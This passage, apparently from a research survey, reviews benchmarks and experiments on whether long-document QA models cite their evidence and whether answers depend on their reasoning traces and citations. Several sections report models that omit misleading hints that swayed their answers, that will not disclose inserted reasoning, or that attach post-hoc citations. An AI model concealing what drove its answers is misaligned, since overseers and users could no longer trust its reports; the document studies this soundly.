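Later audits find the same gap between answers and citations. *DuSE-Bench* (2026) tested four models on questions that draw on long dialogues and documents, with a search step to select the material. Between 82% and 89% of the responses with correct content did not cite all the required evidence, which fits the low joint accuracy in Banerjee and colleagues' prompt experiments. Models with more accurate content did not necessarily cite better. GPT-5.1's content accuracy was 12.7 points higher than GPT-4.1-mini's, but its citation F1 was only 0.7 points higher.

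Some models cite too much instead. *ResearchQA* (2026) asks eight models about scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the most complete answers but had the lowest citation precision, because it found the right material but added unnecessary citations. For the analyst, extra citations are a smaller problem than a missing amendment, provided the list stays short enough to check.

Citing the exact passage is harder than citing the right document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), the best F1 on a set of expert questions was 94% for documents but about 34% for the supporting text within them. DocScope's scores are also higher for pages than for regions.

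*WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark of 481 questions whose answers depend on evidence scattered naturally through a text. The questions cover 214 long sources, mainly technical incident reports and little-known fiction. The researchers first looked for connected passages in each source, then wrote a question about them. They discarded questions that models could answer without the source or from a single clue, and kept 13.7% of the 3,506 candidates.

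One question, about a literary text of about 950,000 tokens, asks for a comparison of two characters who wrongly appear guilty because of missing communication. An aunt burned the letters that would have cleared one character. A marriage certificate and an account of failed wartime letters cleared the other much later. The relevant passages are about 9% and 80% of the way through the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained both cases and scored 96.7%, while GPT-5.1 recovered only part of the comparison and scored 45.7%.

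Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.3% overall, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.0%. Most models' scores declined gradually from the shortest texts to the longest. Scores also varied by type of reasoning, averaging 70% across all 18 models when several clues pointed to one answer and 49% when the question asked what would have happened under different circumstances. For example, to answer "Would the company have met its limit without the amendment?", a model has to distinguish the actual definitions from the hypothetical ones.

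WILDTRACE doesn't audit citations. Its judges compare each answer with a list of required points without seeing the source, so a high score means that the answer contains the right facts and connections, but not that a reader could trace them to the source. Some low scores have little to do with reasoning, because a model got no credit for a question if the source didn't fit in its context window.

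*XL-DocBench* (2026) also scores answers, and its results suggest a reason why models leave evidence out. On very long documents, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 39.8% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 37.3%. Questions that required checking whether a set of items was complete were among the hardest, and the best score on them was 30.8%. Citing all the evidence requires the same kind of check, because the model has to establish that no other page is relevant.

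### Whether reasoning first improves the citations

Reasoning improves answers on the same kind of documents. In *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), switching on thinking raised answer scores on MMLongBench-Doc by about 4 to 6 points in five of six configurations. The study, which did not score citations, found larger gains when the model received the whole document than when a search step had already chosen the pages.

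Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MMLongCite*, scored both. They gave models images of pages, slides and other material totalling up to 128,000 tokens, numbered each image, and required the models to cite the numbers in their answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers and the support for each claim. Three of the models ran with thinking off and on. These are their results for single documents and for questions that combine several slides or articles:

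| Model and task | Correctness, off → on | Citation precision, off → on | Citation recall, off → on | Citation F1, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, single document | 55.3 → 61.6 | 55.7 → 55.2 | 46.0 → 33.1 | 48.7 → 39.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, several sources | 61.6 → 67.8 | 56.4 → 59.4 | 52.8 → 44.6 | 52.8 → 48.6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, single document | 54.3 → 59.2 | 48.6 → 47.3 | 44.5 → 35.5 | 45.1 → 38.7 |
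| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT, several sources | 68.5 → 72.5 | 62.7 → 63.5 | 61.0 → 53.8 | 60.4 → 56.0 |
| GLM-4.6V, single document | 64.5 → 70.9 | 58.8 → 62.8 | 53.1 → 58.5 | 54.0 → 59.0 |
| GLM-4.6V, several sources | 72.1 → 75.4 | 66.5 → 69.2 | 65.1 → 72.0 | 63.7 → 68.2 |

Thinking made the answers more correct in all six rows. It improved GLM-4.6V's citations, but both MiMo models supported fewer of their claims with citations. On single documents, MiMo-VL-7B-RL gained 6 points in correctness and lost 13 in citation recall. Judging that model only by the correctness of its answers would miss that they had become harder to verify.

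Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make a model more conservative about citing, and that training determines whether this happens. Alternatively, the model may work through the evidence in its trace and then write a short answer without repeating all the sources. If so, a prompt that requires a citation for every claim in the visible answer might restore some of the missing citations, but the experiment did not test this.

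Copying errors may contribute too. In a follow-up to the test of lookups after reasoning, *RecaLLM* gave models the correct key and the exact text leading up to the value, and they still often made up the value. Quotations are therefore worth checking against the document even when the reasoning around them is sound.

The thinking mode in these tests also differs from a prompt that asks for exact quotations first. Berchansky and colleagues found that such a prompt improved GPT-4's citations of short passages. *MMLongCite* doesn't include such prompts, so it doesn't show whether the same instruction would help with a 240-page agreement. It did find that citation quality fell faster than correctness as inputs grew longer, so results from short inputs may not carry over to long ones.

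### Valid citations that count as errors

An audit can mark a good citation as wrong. Suppose page 40 of the loan agreement contains a summary that repeats the amended definition from page 231. A response citing pages 12, 187 and 40 would support its conclusion, but its page F1 would be 67% if the annotators had marked pages 12, 187 and 231.

Feng and colleagues checked how often their annotation left out valid evidence. Reviewers classified 150 cases, drawn from three models, of pages outside the marked evidence. Of these, 73% were only loosely related to the question, and 14% did not support what the model had taken from them. Another 11% were valid duplicates of the marked evidence, and 3% contained necessary evidence that the annotators had missed. For GPT-5.4, the last two groups made up 11 of 50 cases, so its true page precision is probably somewhat higher than its score.

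System rankings can also change when a document repeats the same evidence. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) rescored the quotations of 91 systems, accepting equivalent passages as well as the one in the answer key. GPT-4.1 with image input stayed first, and its score rose from 0.736 to 0.790. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose too, but its rank fell from 9th to 19th because other systems gained more. Annual reports often give the same figure in a summary, a table and a note, so an audit should accept any of them unless the question asks for a particular one.

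### Errors by the judges

Most of these audits use a language model to judge whether citations support the statements, and its judgments differ from human ones. Zhang and colleagues had people check 1,064 statements and 909 citations. GPT-4o agreed with them on 75.0% of the recall judgments and 88.8% of the precision judgments. It was stricter, partly because cited sentences contained unclear pronouns. GLM-4's citation F1 was 60.2 according to the human reviewers and 47.1 according to GPT-4o. The reviewers and GPT-4o ranked the three models in the same order, so GPT-4o was more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how many citations a reader would accept.

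On 150 DocScope responses, Qwen3.6-Plus, used as a judge, agreed with people about 97% of the time on whether an answer was correct, compared with 80% for the older MMLongBench-Doc method, which extracts a short answer and compares it by type. Judgments about regions are less certain because people also disagree about them. Agreement among the human annotators was 0.89 for answers, 0.61 for facts and 0.53 for regions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A difference of a few points between two models' region scores is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

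### Citations added after the answer

Audits also can't establish causal faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually used the cited passages to produce its answer. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' procedure, GLM-4 answered first, a search program selected passages related to the answer, and GLM-4 then chose supporting sentences from them. Its citation F1 was 65.8, almost the same as the 65.4 it scored when citing as it answered.

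Citations added after an answer is written can't have influenced it. The score doesn't show whether GLM-4 relied on the same passages when it first read the text. Finding out requires an intervention, such as masking those passages.

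## Intervention tests of whether answers depend on the evidence and the reasoning

Intervention tests change the cited evidence or the reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes. In one test on long documents, most correct answers depended on the cited evidence. But other tests show that once a model has written a conclusion in its trace, it often repeats that conclusion even when the evidence contradicts it.

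### Changing one thing at a time

A tester could raise the limit on page 187 of the loan agreement from 3.5 to 4.0, or leave the agreement alone and change the calculation in the trace from 360 / 100 = 3.6 to 340 / 100 = 3.4. In both cases, a model whose answer depends on the changed figure should now answer that the company will stay within its limit.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the tester also needs a control, such as an edit to an irrelevant clause about postal addresses. If that edit changes the answer as often as an edit to the evidence does, the test does little to show that the answer depends on the evidence.

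An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the edited passage, but another page may also state the original limit, or the model may have noticed the wrong sum and corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates these reactions to an altered step. In one example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, but the altered step says she buys 7, for a total of 12. A model can ignore the step and answer 8, correct the mistake and answer 8, or carry on with 12. Either answer of 8 looks independent of the trace, but a model that corrected the mistake must have taken the step into account.

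### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

Researchers at Anthropic developed several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected its traces, which averaged four sentences. They cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In a separate test, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

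In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on easy school science questions. The model already got 96% of those science questions right without reasoning, which left little for the reasoning to change.

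How much the answers depended on the trace also had little to do with whether the trace improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the trace raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

In a further test, replacing the trace with dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from extra computation alone. Accuracy also barely changed when another model reworded the trace, so the benefit didn't come from the exact wording either.

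In seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning. However, a larger model may be able to answer more of the questions without reasoning, in which case its trace could be an accurate account of reasoning it didn't need. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe how the model reached its answers.

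The analyst's question needs three passages and a calculation, so it is more like the algebra problems than the science questions, and its answer probably depends on the written steps. However, this is inferred from short questions and an old model. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that later studies have found that instruction-tuned models and reasoning models rely on their traces in different ways.

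Splitting a question into parts seems to make the answer depend more on the reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a mistake in the reasoning steps changed models' answers most often when they had answered each part of the question separately, and least often when they had written an ordinary reasoning trace. This supports asking for the definition, the limit and the amendments in separate requests, because correcting a wrong limit is then more likely to correct the answer.

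### Influences that the answer leaves out

A trace can affect the answer and still omit something else that affected it. Anthropic tested this on reasoning models in 2025 by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. When a model switched to the suggested option, its trace often didn't mention the hint. A file of loan papers could contain a similar hint, such as a covering email from the borrower saying it expects to stay within its limits.

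*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a larger test of this kind, with misleading hints and 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it only in the trace 55.4% of the time, only in the visible answer 0.5% of the time, and nowhere 11.8% of the time. So in about two-thirds of the cases, the visible answer gave no sign of the hint. Users may be able to read only that answer if a product hides or summarizes the trace.

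*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also intervened on the reasoning trace itself. It inserted a sentence telling the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, then checked whether the model would disclose this reason. The inserted reasoning shaped the models' outputs, but the models would not disclose it.

Asking a model whether its answer came from the document may not replace an intervention test, because the model's report can stay the same when the evidence changes. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) tested such reports with questions that models could answer from memory. It supplied a paragraph with a false answer and kept the cases in which the model reported the document as its source. It then deleted the paragraph or replaced it with an irrelevant one, keeping the question and answer in place. The models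 still named the document in 98.4–100% of cases. When a model had originally credited its own knowledge, inserting a relevant paragraph never changed its report.

These reports may often be right about where the answer first came from, but they evidently don't depend on whether the relevant paragraph is there. Perhaps the model infers the source from the answer, since an answer that contradicts its training data probably came from the document. That inference wouldn't help with a correct figure that appears in both the training data and the annual report.

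### Correct citations the model may not have used

A model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that agrees with the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. The paper defines a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, on real search questions with five short passages from Wikipedia. They took statements of a few words from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", appended each one to a different passage, and asked the question again. The bare words add no factual support, so the model should not cite a passage because of them.

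When the words were in a randomly chosen passage, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The figure was 57% when the words were in a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% when they were in a passage that it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues describe up to 57% of the citations as post-rationalised, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The experiment shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but not that the answer came from memory, because the researchers never removed the passage that originally supported it. A model could take the answer from the right passage and then choose citations by matching words. The researchers also tested only one model, and they acknowledge that their method assumes the added words don't alter how the model produces the answer.

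Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about prompts that put citations first, because Command R+ predicts which passages to cite before it writes its answer and was still easily misled.

Removing each source in turn is a more direct test. *ProvenAI* (2026) records whether removing a source changes the answer or the other citations, and treats this as separate from whether the citations match the expected documents. For a contract, the tester would have to remove every copy of a fact. If a summary on page 40 repeats the limit from page 187, deleting only one of those pages may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both.

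### Masking the cited parts of a document

The clearest evidence on document citations comes from *DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a system built on Qwen3-VL-8B by researchers at Baidu and Tsinghua University. It answers questions in three stages:

1. The model looks at small, low-resolution images of every page and selects the pages that seem relevant.
2. A separate program divides those pages into blocks, such as paragraphs, tables and charts, and gives each one a label.
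3. The model reads the labelled blocks and images of the selected pages at higher resolution. It writes a graph, then the answer.

Each item in the graph is either a block that the model cites or a conclusion drawn from earlier items. For the loan agreement, blocks from pages 12 and 231 would lead to the item "borrowings are $360 million", which would lead to the ratio. A block from page 187 would supply the limit, and comparing the ratio with the limit would give the answer.

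On MMLongBench-Doc, whose documents average 47.5 pages, the complete system answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.5% for the original model. A program confirmed that 99.5% of the cited blocks existed. To test whether the model had used the cited blocks, Xiang and colleagues masked them and ran the question again. As a control, they masked an equal number of blocks that the graph did not cite.

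Of the 363 answerable questions that the system had answered correctly with valid citations, 319 met the conditions for the main test. Masking the cited blocks changed the answer in 264 of the 319 cases (82.8%), while masking uncited blocks changed it in 30 of 313 (9.6%). The difference is far too large to be chance, and it shows that most of these answers depended on the cited blocks.

The selected cases leave out every question that the system got wrong. This limits how widely the finding applies, because an analyst doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong. A wrong answer might depend just as strongly on its citations, for example if the model cites last year's limit and uses it, or it might depend on them very little.

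The control could also have been stricter, since an uncited block might be a page heading, which no one would expect to affect the answer. Masking the 2026 limit on page 187 would be a better comparison for masking the 2027 limit, because it would show whether the model relied on the right row or on the table in general.

In 55 cases, masking all the cited blocks left the answer unchanged. The selected pages may have stated the fact elsewhere, or the model may have known it or guessed. Such answers seem fairly common, since the system also correctly answered 20% of the single-page questions for which it failed to select the page that annotators had marked.

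The test doesn't show that the graph describes how the model reached its answer. The model has access to the blocks while writing both the graph and the answer, so it could take "3.5" directly from page 187, get the answer from that, and produce a graph that happens to cite the same block. Masking the block would change the answer in that case too. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the cited evidence matters to the prediction. To test the graph, a researcher would have to leave the blocks unchanged and edit one of the graph's conclusions, for instance by changing $360 million to $340 million.

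The final stage read about 6,200 tokens on average, mostly from the selected pages, rather than the whole document. The experiment therefore shows what the model used from a few pages, after an earlier stage had discarded the rest.

### When the trace and the evidence disagree

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, varied the reasoning trace and the evidence separately. They took multi-hop questions from the HotpotQA and MuSiQue datasets, with the paragraphs needed to answer them, and made a second version of each question's paragraphs by replacing the answer throughout with a different one of the same type. For example, they changed Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. They kept a question only if another model gave the original answer from the original paragraphs and the new answer from the edited ones, which left 683 questions from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

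Each tested model then wrote one trace from the original paragraphs and another from the edited ones. The researchers kept only the questions for which each trace stated the answer from its own version and not the other answer. They then swapped the traces, giving the model the original paragraphs with the trace from the edited version, or the reverse. Because the paragraphs and the trace now supported different answers, the model's final answer showed which one it had followed.

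The researchers had the model answer in one of two ways, with the same trace and evidence in both. In a continuation, they placed the stored trace in the model's own thinking section, after the current evidence, and the model then wrote the answer immediately. In a separate call, they turned thinking off and sent a new request containing the question, the trace and the evidence, in that order.

On HotpotQA, when the current evidence conflicted with an outdated conclusion, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 24.0% of cases when continuing and in 78.0% when it answered in a separate call. It repeated the outdated conclusion in 69.4% of cases when continuing and in 15.9% when it answered separately.

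The researchers also measured how much the trace helped when it agreed with the evidence, by comparing accuracy with and without it. For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, the trace added 4.7 points under both arrangements. Results for all three models tested both ways are below, without distractors in the input:

| Dataset and model | Gain from trace, continuing | Gain from trace, separate call | Followed evidence, continuing | Followed evidence, separate call |
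|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | +4.7 | +4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | +5.2 | +8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | +6.6 | +3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | +13.7 | +11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | +14.4 | +19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | +14.1 | +9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

A tester who only deleted the trace would have concluded that the model relied on it about equally under both arrangements. Deletion measures how much the trace helps, but a tester must make the sources conflict to see which one prevails. Many earlier tests, including those that cut a trace short, have this weakness.

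Much of the difference comes from the order of the text. When Li and colleagues put the evidence before the trace in a separate call, Gemma4-E4B followed the evidence 36.4 points less often on HotpotQA and Qwen3-14B 31.3 points less often, but gpt-oss-20b only 7.2 points less often. Telling the model that the trace was its own earlier reasoning made it slightly more likely to follow the evidence instead of the trace.

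These results complicate the usual advice to put the document first, which concerns prompts with a document and a new question. When a prompt also contains old notes that may be out of date, it is probably safer to put the current passages after the notes. This is more practical for a handful of quoted passages than for a whole agreement, because moving the agreement would lose the savings from keeping it at the start.

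Knowledge from training also affects how often a model follows an outdated trace. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model tested only with separate calls, followed the outdated trace in 16.1% of cases when the trace gave the invented answer, and in 54.4% when the trace gave the real answer and the evidence contained the invented one. Some edited paragraphs may have contained leftover clues to the original answer, but knowledge from training is an obvious explanation for much of the difference.

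Adding the datasets' irrelevant paragraphs as distractors often reduced how frequently the models followed the evidence. In a separate call, gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence in 41.3% of the MuSiQue conflicts, down from 62.1% without distractors. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 60.1% to 45.5%, while Gemma4-E4B's barely changed, at 73.9%.

### The last line of the trace

For two Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues also tested which part of the trace the answer depended on. They kept the full evidence in the input and supplied only the last line of the trace, which usually contains the conclusion. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the score with the full trace. Removing only the last line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

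Changing the conclusion in the trace caused more errors than deleting evidence from it. The researchers took questions that four Qwen3 models had answered correctly and replaced the right answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 40% and 64% of the answers became wrong, even though the correct evidence was still there. When the researchers instead deleted the step that most resembled a supporting sentence, only 5% to 16% became wrong.

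So in the loan agreement example, a model that has written "the ratio is 3.2, so the company complies" may repeat that conclusion even if the correct quotation from page 231 is a few lines above. Fixing a wrong quotation in a finished trace may therefore not fix the answer. But an early mistake can still matter while the trace is incomplete, because it may lead to a wrong last line. Lanham and colleagues let the model continue reasoning after each inserted mistake, whereas Li and colleagues edited completed traces.

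The effect of removing evidence also depends on when it is removed. Removing all the evidence after Qwen3-4B had written its trace changed 24.0% of its HotpotQA answers, while removing the trace changed 44.8%. The model had already used the evidence to write the trace, so the smaller effect doesn't mean the evidence was unimportant. When models wrote traces from distractors alone, at most 23% of the traces contained the right answer.

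Removing distractors should therefore help most when it is done before the model starts reasoning. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% with distractors present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed after it had written its reasoning trace, and 47.0% when they were removed before it started reasoning.

A list of the supporting sentences, cut to the same length as the trace, worked about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and 2.2 to 2.7 points better on MuSiQue. This is encouraging for prompts that ask for quotations, but the researchers chose those sentences using the datasets' annotations, and a model has to find them itself.

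### Asking for a check and reasoning again

Many prompts for long documents end by telling the model to check its answer. Li and colleagues tested such an instruction on Qwen3-14B. They told the model that the reasoning might be outdated, and that it should "check each step against the EVIDENCE" and follow the evidence if the two conflicted. The old reasoning trace stayed in the thinking section, as in an ordinary continuation.

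In another version, the model reasoned again from the current evidence. The prompt included the old trace, but only as previous notes that might be outdated or wrong. The table shows how often each method produced an answer that followed the current evidence:

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the old trace | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| Continue, with an instruction to check | 12.9% | 9.8% |
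| Answer in a separate call | 60.1% | 40.7% |
| Reason again, with the old trace as notes | 86.6% | 80.8% |

The instruction to check did not help at all. Having the model reason again corrected most of the conflicts, and on HotpotQA it brought accuracy close to the 90.2% the model reached when it first reasoned from each version. It also roughly doubled the generated text, from about 77 tokens per answer to 145, including the original trace.

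The instruction may have failed because the model had no room to write out a check. The prompt closed the thinking section straight after the old trace and opened the answer. On average, the trace took up 68 of the 77 tokens, so the model wrote only about nine more and could only have detected the conflict while producing them. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding "verify your answer" to a prompt that leaves no space for verification, but it doesn't show that written reviews fail.

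To follow the review prompt for the loan agreement, the model must write new text based on the document, which is closer to reasoning again. However, the draft and its conclusion stay in the input. It is more cautious to send the agreement in a new request and have the model work out the answer before comparing it with the draft. This also suits an analyst who receives another amendment after asking the question. None of the tests compared these forms of review, so the advice is an extrapolation from one model and one wording.

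### How far the results extend to long inputs

The inputs in these conflicts were short. HotpotQA supplies ten paragraphs per question and MuSiQue twenty, and the researchers cut the MuSiQue texts at 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens. The loan agreement is nearly 40 times as long as those shortened texts, so applying the results to it is an inference.

The effect of distractors suggests that an outdated conclusion could be even harder to correct when the document is long, because the trace states the conclusion in one line while the evidence against it may be three clauses among thousands. Reasoning again might also work less well, because the model would have to find all three clauses again. But a longer trace may contain more quotations and less certain conclusions than the traces in this experiment, many of which were only a few lines long.

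There seems to be no crossed test of this kind on a document of 100,000 tokens or more. The closest experiment, in *Trace as State* (2026), uses novels of 400,000 to 700,000 tokens. Models answered each question five times, then answered it again with all five saved traces placed either before the novel or between the novel and the question. This can show whether the traces are more useful in one position than the other. But the experiment doesn't change the novel to conflict with the traces, so it can't show which source the model would follow when the two disagree.

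Adding long irrelevant text, which shortened traces in *Reasoning Shift*, is another kind of intervention. When the researchers read the traces of Qwen3-32B, they found only brief remarks dismissing the added text as irrelevant. A reader of those traces could not have known that the text affected how much the model reasoned. Distractors in a 240-page agreement could likewise shorten a model's search for amendments without the trace showing it.

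Researchers can't test the trace in products that return only a summary of it, because they need to edit the trace itself, but they can still test the evidence by editing a copy of the document. Before relying on a model to answer fifty questions about loan agreements, the bank could change a few limits and definitions in test copies, along with some unrelated clauses, and see which answers change. The new figures should differ from the usual ones, since a model that fills in typical terms would otherwise pass.

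## Training experiments that reward quoting and grounded reasoning

A prompt can tell a model to look for later amendments, but it can't make the model better at finding the one on page 231. A model told to quote its evidence can also quote a clause that has nothing to do with its answer. Training changes the model to make certain kinds of reasoning trace more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

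Researchers have used both methods to teach models to quote and reason from long documents. These models' answers usually score several points higher than those of models trained on answers alone. Fewer studies measured whether the evidence also improved, and none seems to have tested directly whether the answers depend on the quotations.

### Training on traces with exact quotations

Zhu and colleagues, whose prompting comparison appears above, used their quoting prompt to produce training examples. Their method, LongRePS, has five steps:

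1. Sample 30 traces for each question from the model that is to be trained.
2. Keep the traces that reach the correct answer.
3. Discard any trace with an excerpt that doesn't match the document exactly.
4. Have a language model score the rest for coherence.
5. Fine-tune the model on the best trace for each question.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 3,000 MuSiQue questions whose texts were lengthened to 10,000–16,000 tokens. About 1,000 questions dropped out at the second step. On new MuSiQue questions, models trained on reasoning traces scored higher than the same models trained on answers alone, by 13.6 points for Llama (60.6 against 47.0) and 3.8 points for Qwen (53.0 against 49.2).

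The reported average gains across a wider set of tasks, including MuSiQue, are 9.3 and 8.1 points. Without MuSiQue, the gain is about 9 points for Qwen and 9 or 10 for Llama. Llama's gain is uncertain because one of its scores is inconsistent with its average, and it's unclear which is right.

Some of this gain arises because answer-only training made the model worse. On the LongBench v2 questions, which have much longer texts, Qwen scored 30.5 on single documents and 32.2 on several documents before any of this training. Training on answers alone cut these scores to 20.7 and 17.4, below the 25% expected from guessing. Training with LongRePS gave 30.5 and 33.9, so it avoided this drop but barely improved on the untrained scores.

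The average scores also show what each filter contributed:

| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 34.7 | 37.1 |
| Traces with correct answers | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| The same, with exact excerpts | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| The same, chosen for coherence | 44.0 | 45.2 |

Most of the improvement came from including written reasoning in the examples. The exact-match filter added only 0.5 and 1.1 points. The filter might improve the quotations more than the answers, but the researchers did not measure how well the trained models quote.

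### What training examples teach

Without such filters, training examples can contain a lot of bad reasoning. In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) audited 1,000 examples from each of seven widely used training datasets for long documents. Their program uses a model to search every part of the document for passages that support the answer, connect those passages and the answer's sentences into steps, and judge whether each step follows from its inputs.

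In these training datasets, 23.3% of the reasoning steps did not follow, and only 43.8% of the examples had every step supported. Intermediate reasoning was missing from 43.4% of the examples, and these two groups overlap. The examples also used little of each document. Documents ten times as long led to only about 40% more evidence, so a model trained on these datasets learns from answers built from a few passages, however long the text is.

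Two people checked 346 of the audited examples, and the stricter one agreed with 92.8% of the judgments about individual steps. The 23.3% figure could therefore be off by several points, but not by enough to make unsupported steps rare.

LongAlign, the dataset with the best-supported reasoning steps, surprisingly produced weaker models than LongMagpie. In LongAlign, an average of about 90% of each example's steps were supported. In LongMagpie, 29% of the examples had more than half of their steps unsupported. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 45.9 on six benchmarks after training on LongMagpie and 41.3 after training on LongAlign, and Qwen3.5-4B showed a similar gap. The datasets differ in many other ways, but a model can evidently learn to answer well from examples with poorly supported reasoning. Answer scores are therefore a poor measure of whether training has improved the reasoning.

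Chen and colleagues also built their own dataset. Their program audits each answer, and if it finds an unsupported step or an unanswered part of the question, it sends that fault back to the model that wrote the answer, for up to three more attempts. Models trained on this dataset scored 2.2 and 3.0 points above LongMagpie. Reducing the number of passages and steps per example to the level of the older datasets lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 1.2 points, about half of its lead. None of their comparisons removes the check for unsupported steps, so the effect of that check is unknown.

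*Facilitating Long Context Understanding via Supervised Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lin, Wong and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongFinanceQA, the training set closest to the bank analyst's work. It consists of synthetic questions about financial documents, with written reasoning before each conclusion. To produce the reasoning, a system of model calls extracts the properties that the question concerns, retrieves the relevant information and summarises it. For the leverage question, the properties would be borrowings, earnings and the limit. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on these examples improved its performance by 28.0% on the financial part of Loong, a benchmark of long documents. The procedure also helped without training, improving GPT-4o-mini's performance on Loong by 20.0%. Both figures measure performance on the benchmark's tasks, not how well the documents support the reasoning.

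Another option is to write the traces from the evidence alone. Li, Saparina and colleagues did this in *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* for questions such as which article in a collection has the fewest authors. They gave a model a list of about 650 tokens with titles, authors and references, and kept the traces that reached the right answer. They then trained a small model to produce the same traces from the full articles, up to 128,000 tokens. They call the method ProxyCoT.

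Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 30.8% of these questions correctly from the full articles. Training on traces that a much larger model wrote from the lists raised this to 38.8%, but traces the larger model wrote from the full articles raised it only to 31.6%. The best result, 46.5%, came from training Qwen3-4B on the lists with reinforcement learning and then on its own traces. The model scored 88.5% when given the lists, so finding the facts in the articles remained the main difficulty. For Gemma3-4B, the larger model's traces worked about equally well whether they were written from the lists or the full articles.

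ProxyCoT's traces are written from a list of facts, so they have no page numbers to cite. A model that imitates them may learn to state facts without showing where they appear in the document, which would make its answers harder for readers to check.

### A reward for quotations

Reinforcement learning usually rewards the right answer and the required format. Under that scheme, a lucky guess about the loan agreement earns full credit, while a response that finds two of the three clauses and then answers wrongly gets no credit for them. LongR, the method of Yu and colleagues, adds a reward for each quotation in the trace. A second model, Qwen3-4B, which does not change during training, measures how predictable the quotation is. For a quotation of T tokens, the loss is

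loss = −(1/T) × sum of ln(probability of each token)

and the reward compares the loss with and without the question and document:

reward = 1 − (loss with the question and document) / (loss without them)

Suppose the second model gives each token of the amendment a probability of about 5% without the question and the agreement, and 74% with them. The losses are 3.0 and 0.3, so the reward is 0.9. Invented clauses and remarks that anyone could have predicted get little or no reward because the agreement doesn't make them more predictable.

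The trace receives the average reward of its quotations, or zero if it has none. This quotation reward is at most 1, compared with 2 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. Averaging means that an irrelevant quotation usually lowers the reward when the others are good. But a trace that quotes only page 187 could receive as much as one that quotes all three clauses, so the formula does not encourage complete evidence.

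On LongBench v2, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 32.8 after training with the ordinary rewards and 36.2 with LongR. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 30.4 with the ordinary rewards and 35.4 with LongR. In a control, the larger model was allowed to quote but not rewarded for it, and it scored 31.8, so permission to quote apparently didn't improve accuracy by itself. Repeated LongR evaluations with different random seeds gave scores from 35.8 to 37.8, so chance in generating the answers doesn't explain the gap, although all of these runs used a single trained model.

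When the researchers rewarded the absolute drop in loss instead of the relative one, the larger model scored 32.4, no better than with the ordinary rewards. They report that the model tended to produce long-winded or obscure quotations, because loss can drop further on text that is very hard to predict.

On the RULER benchmark at 128,000 tokens, the larger model's score on multi-hop questions rose from 30.4 to 45.6, while its needle-test score rose only from 57.6 to 58.6. The training therefore seems to help more with combining passages than with finding a single one.

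### A reward for changing the evidence

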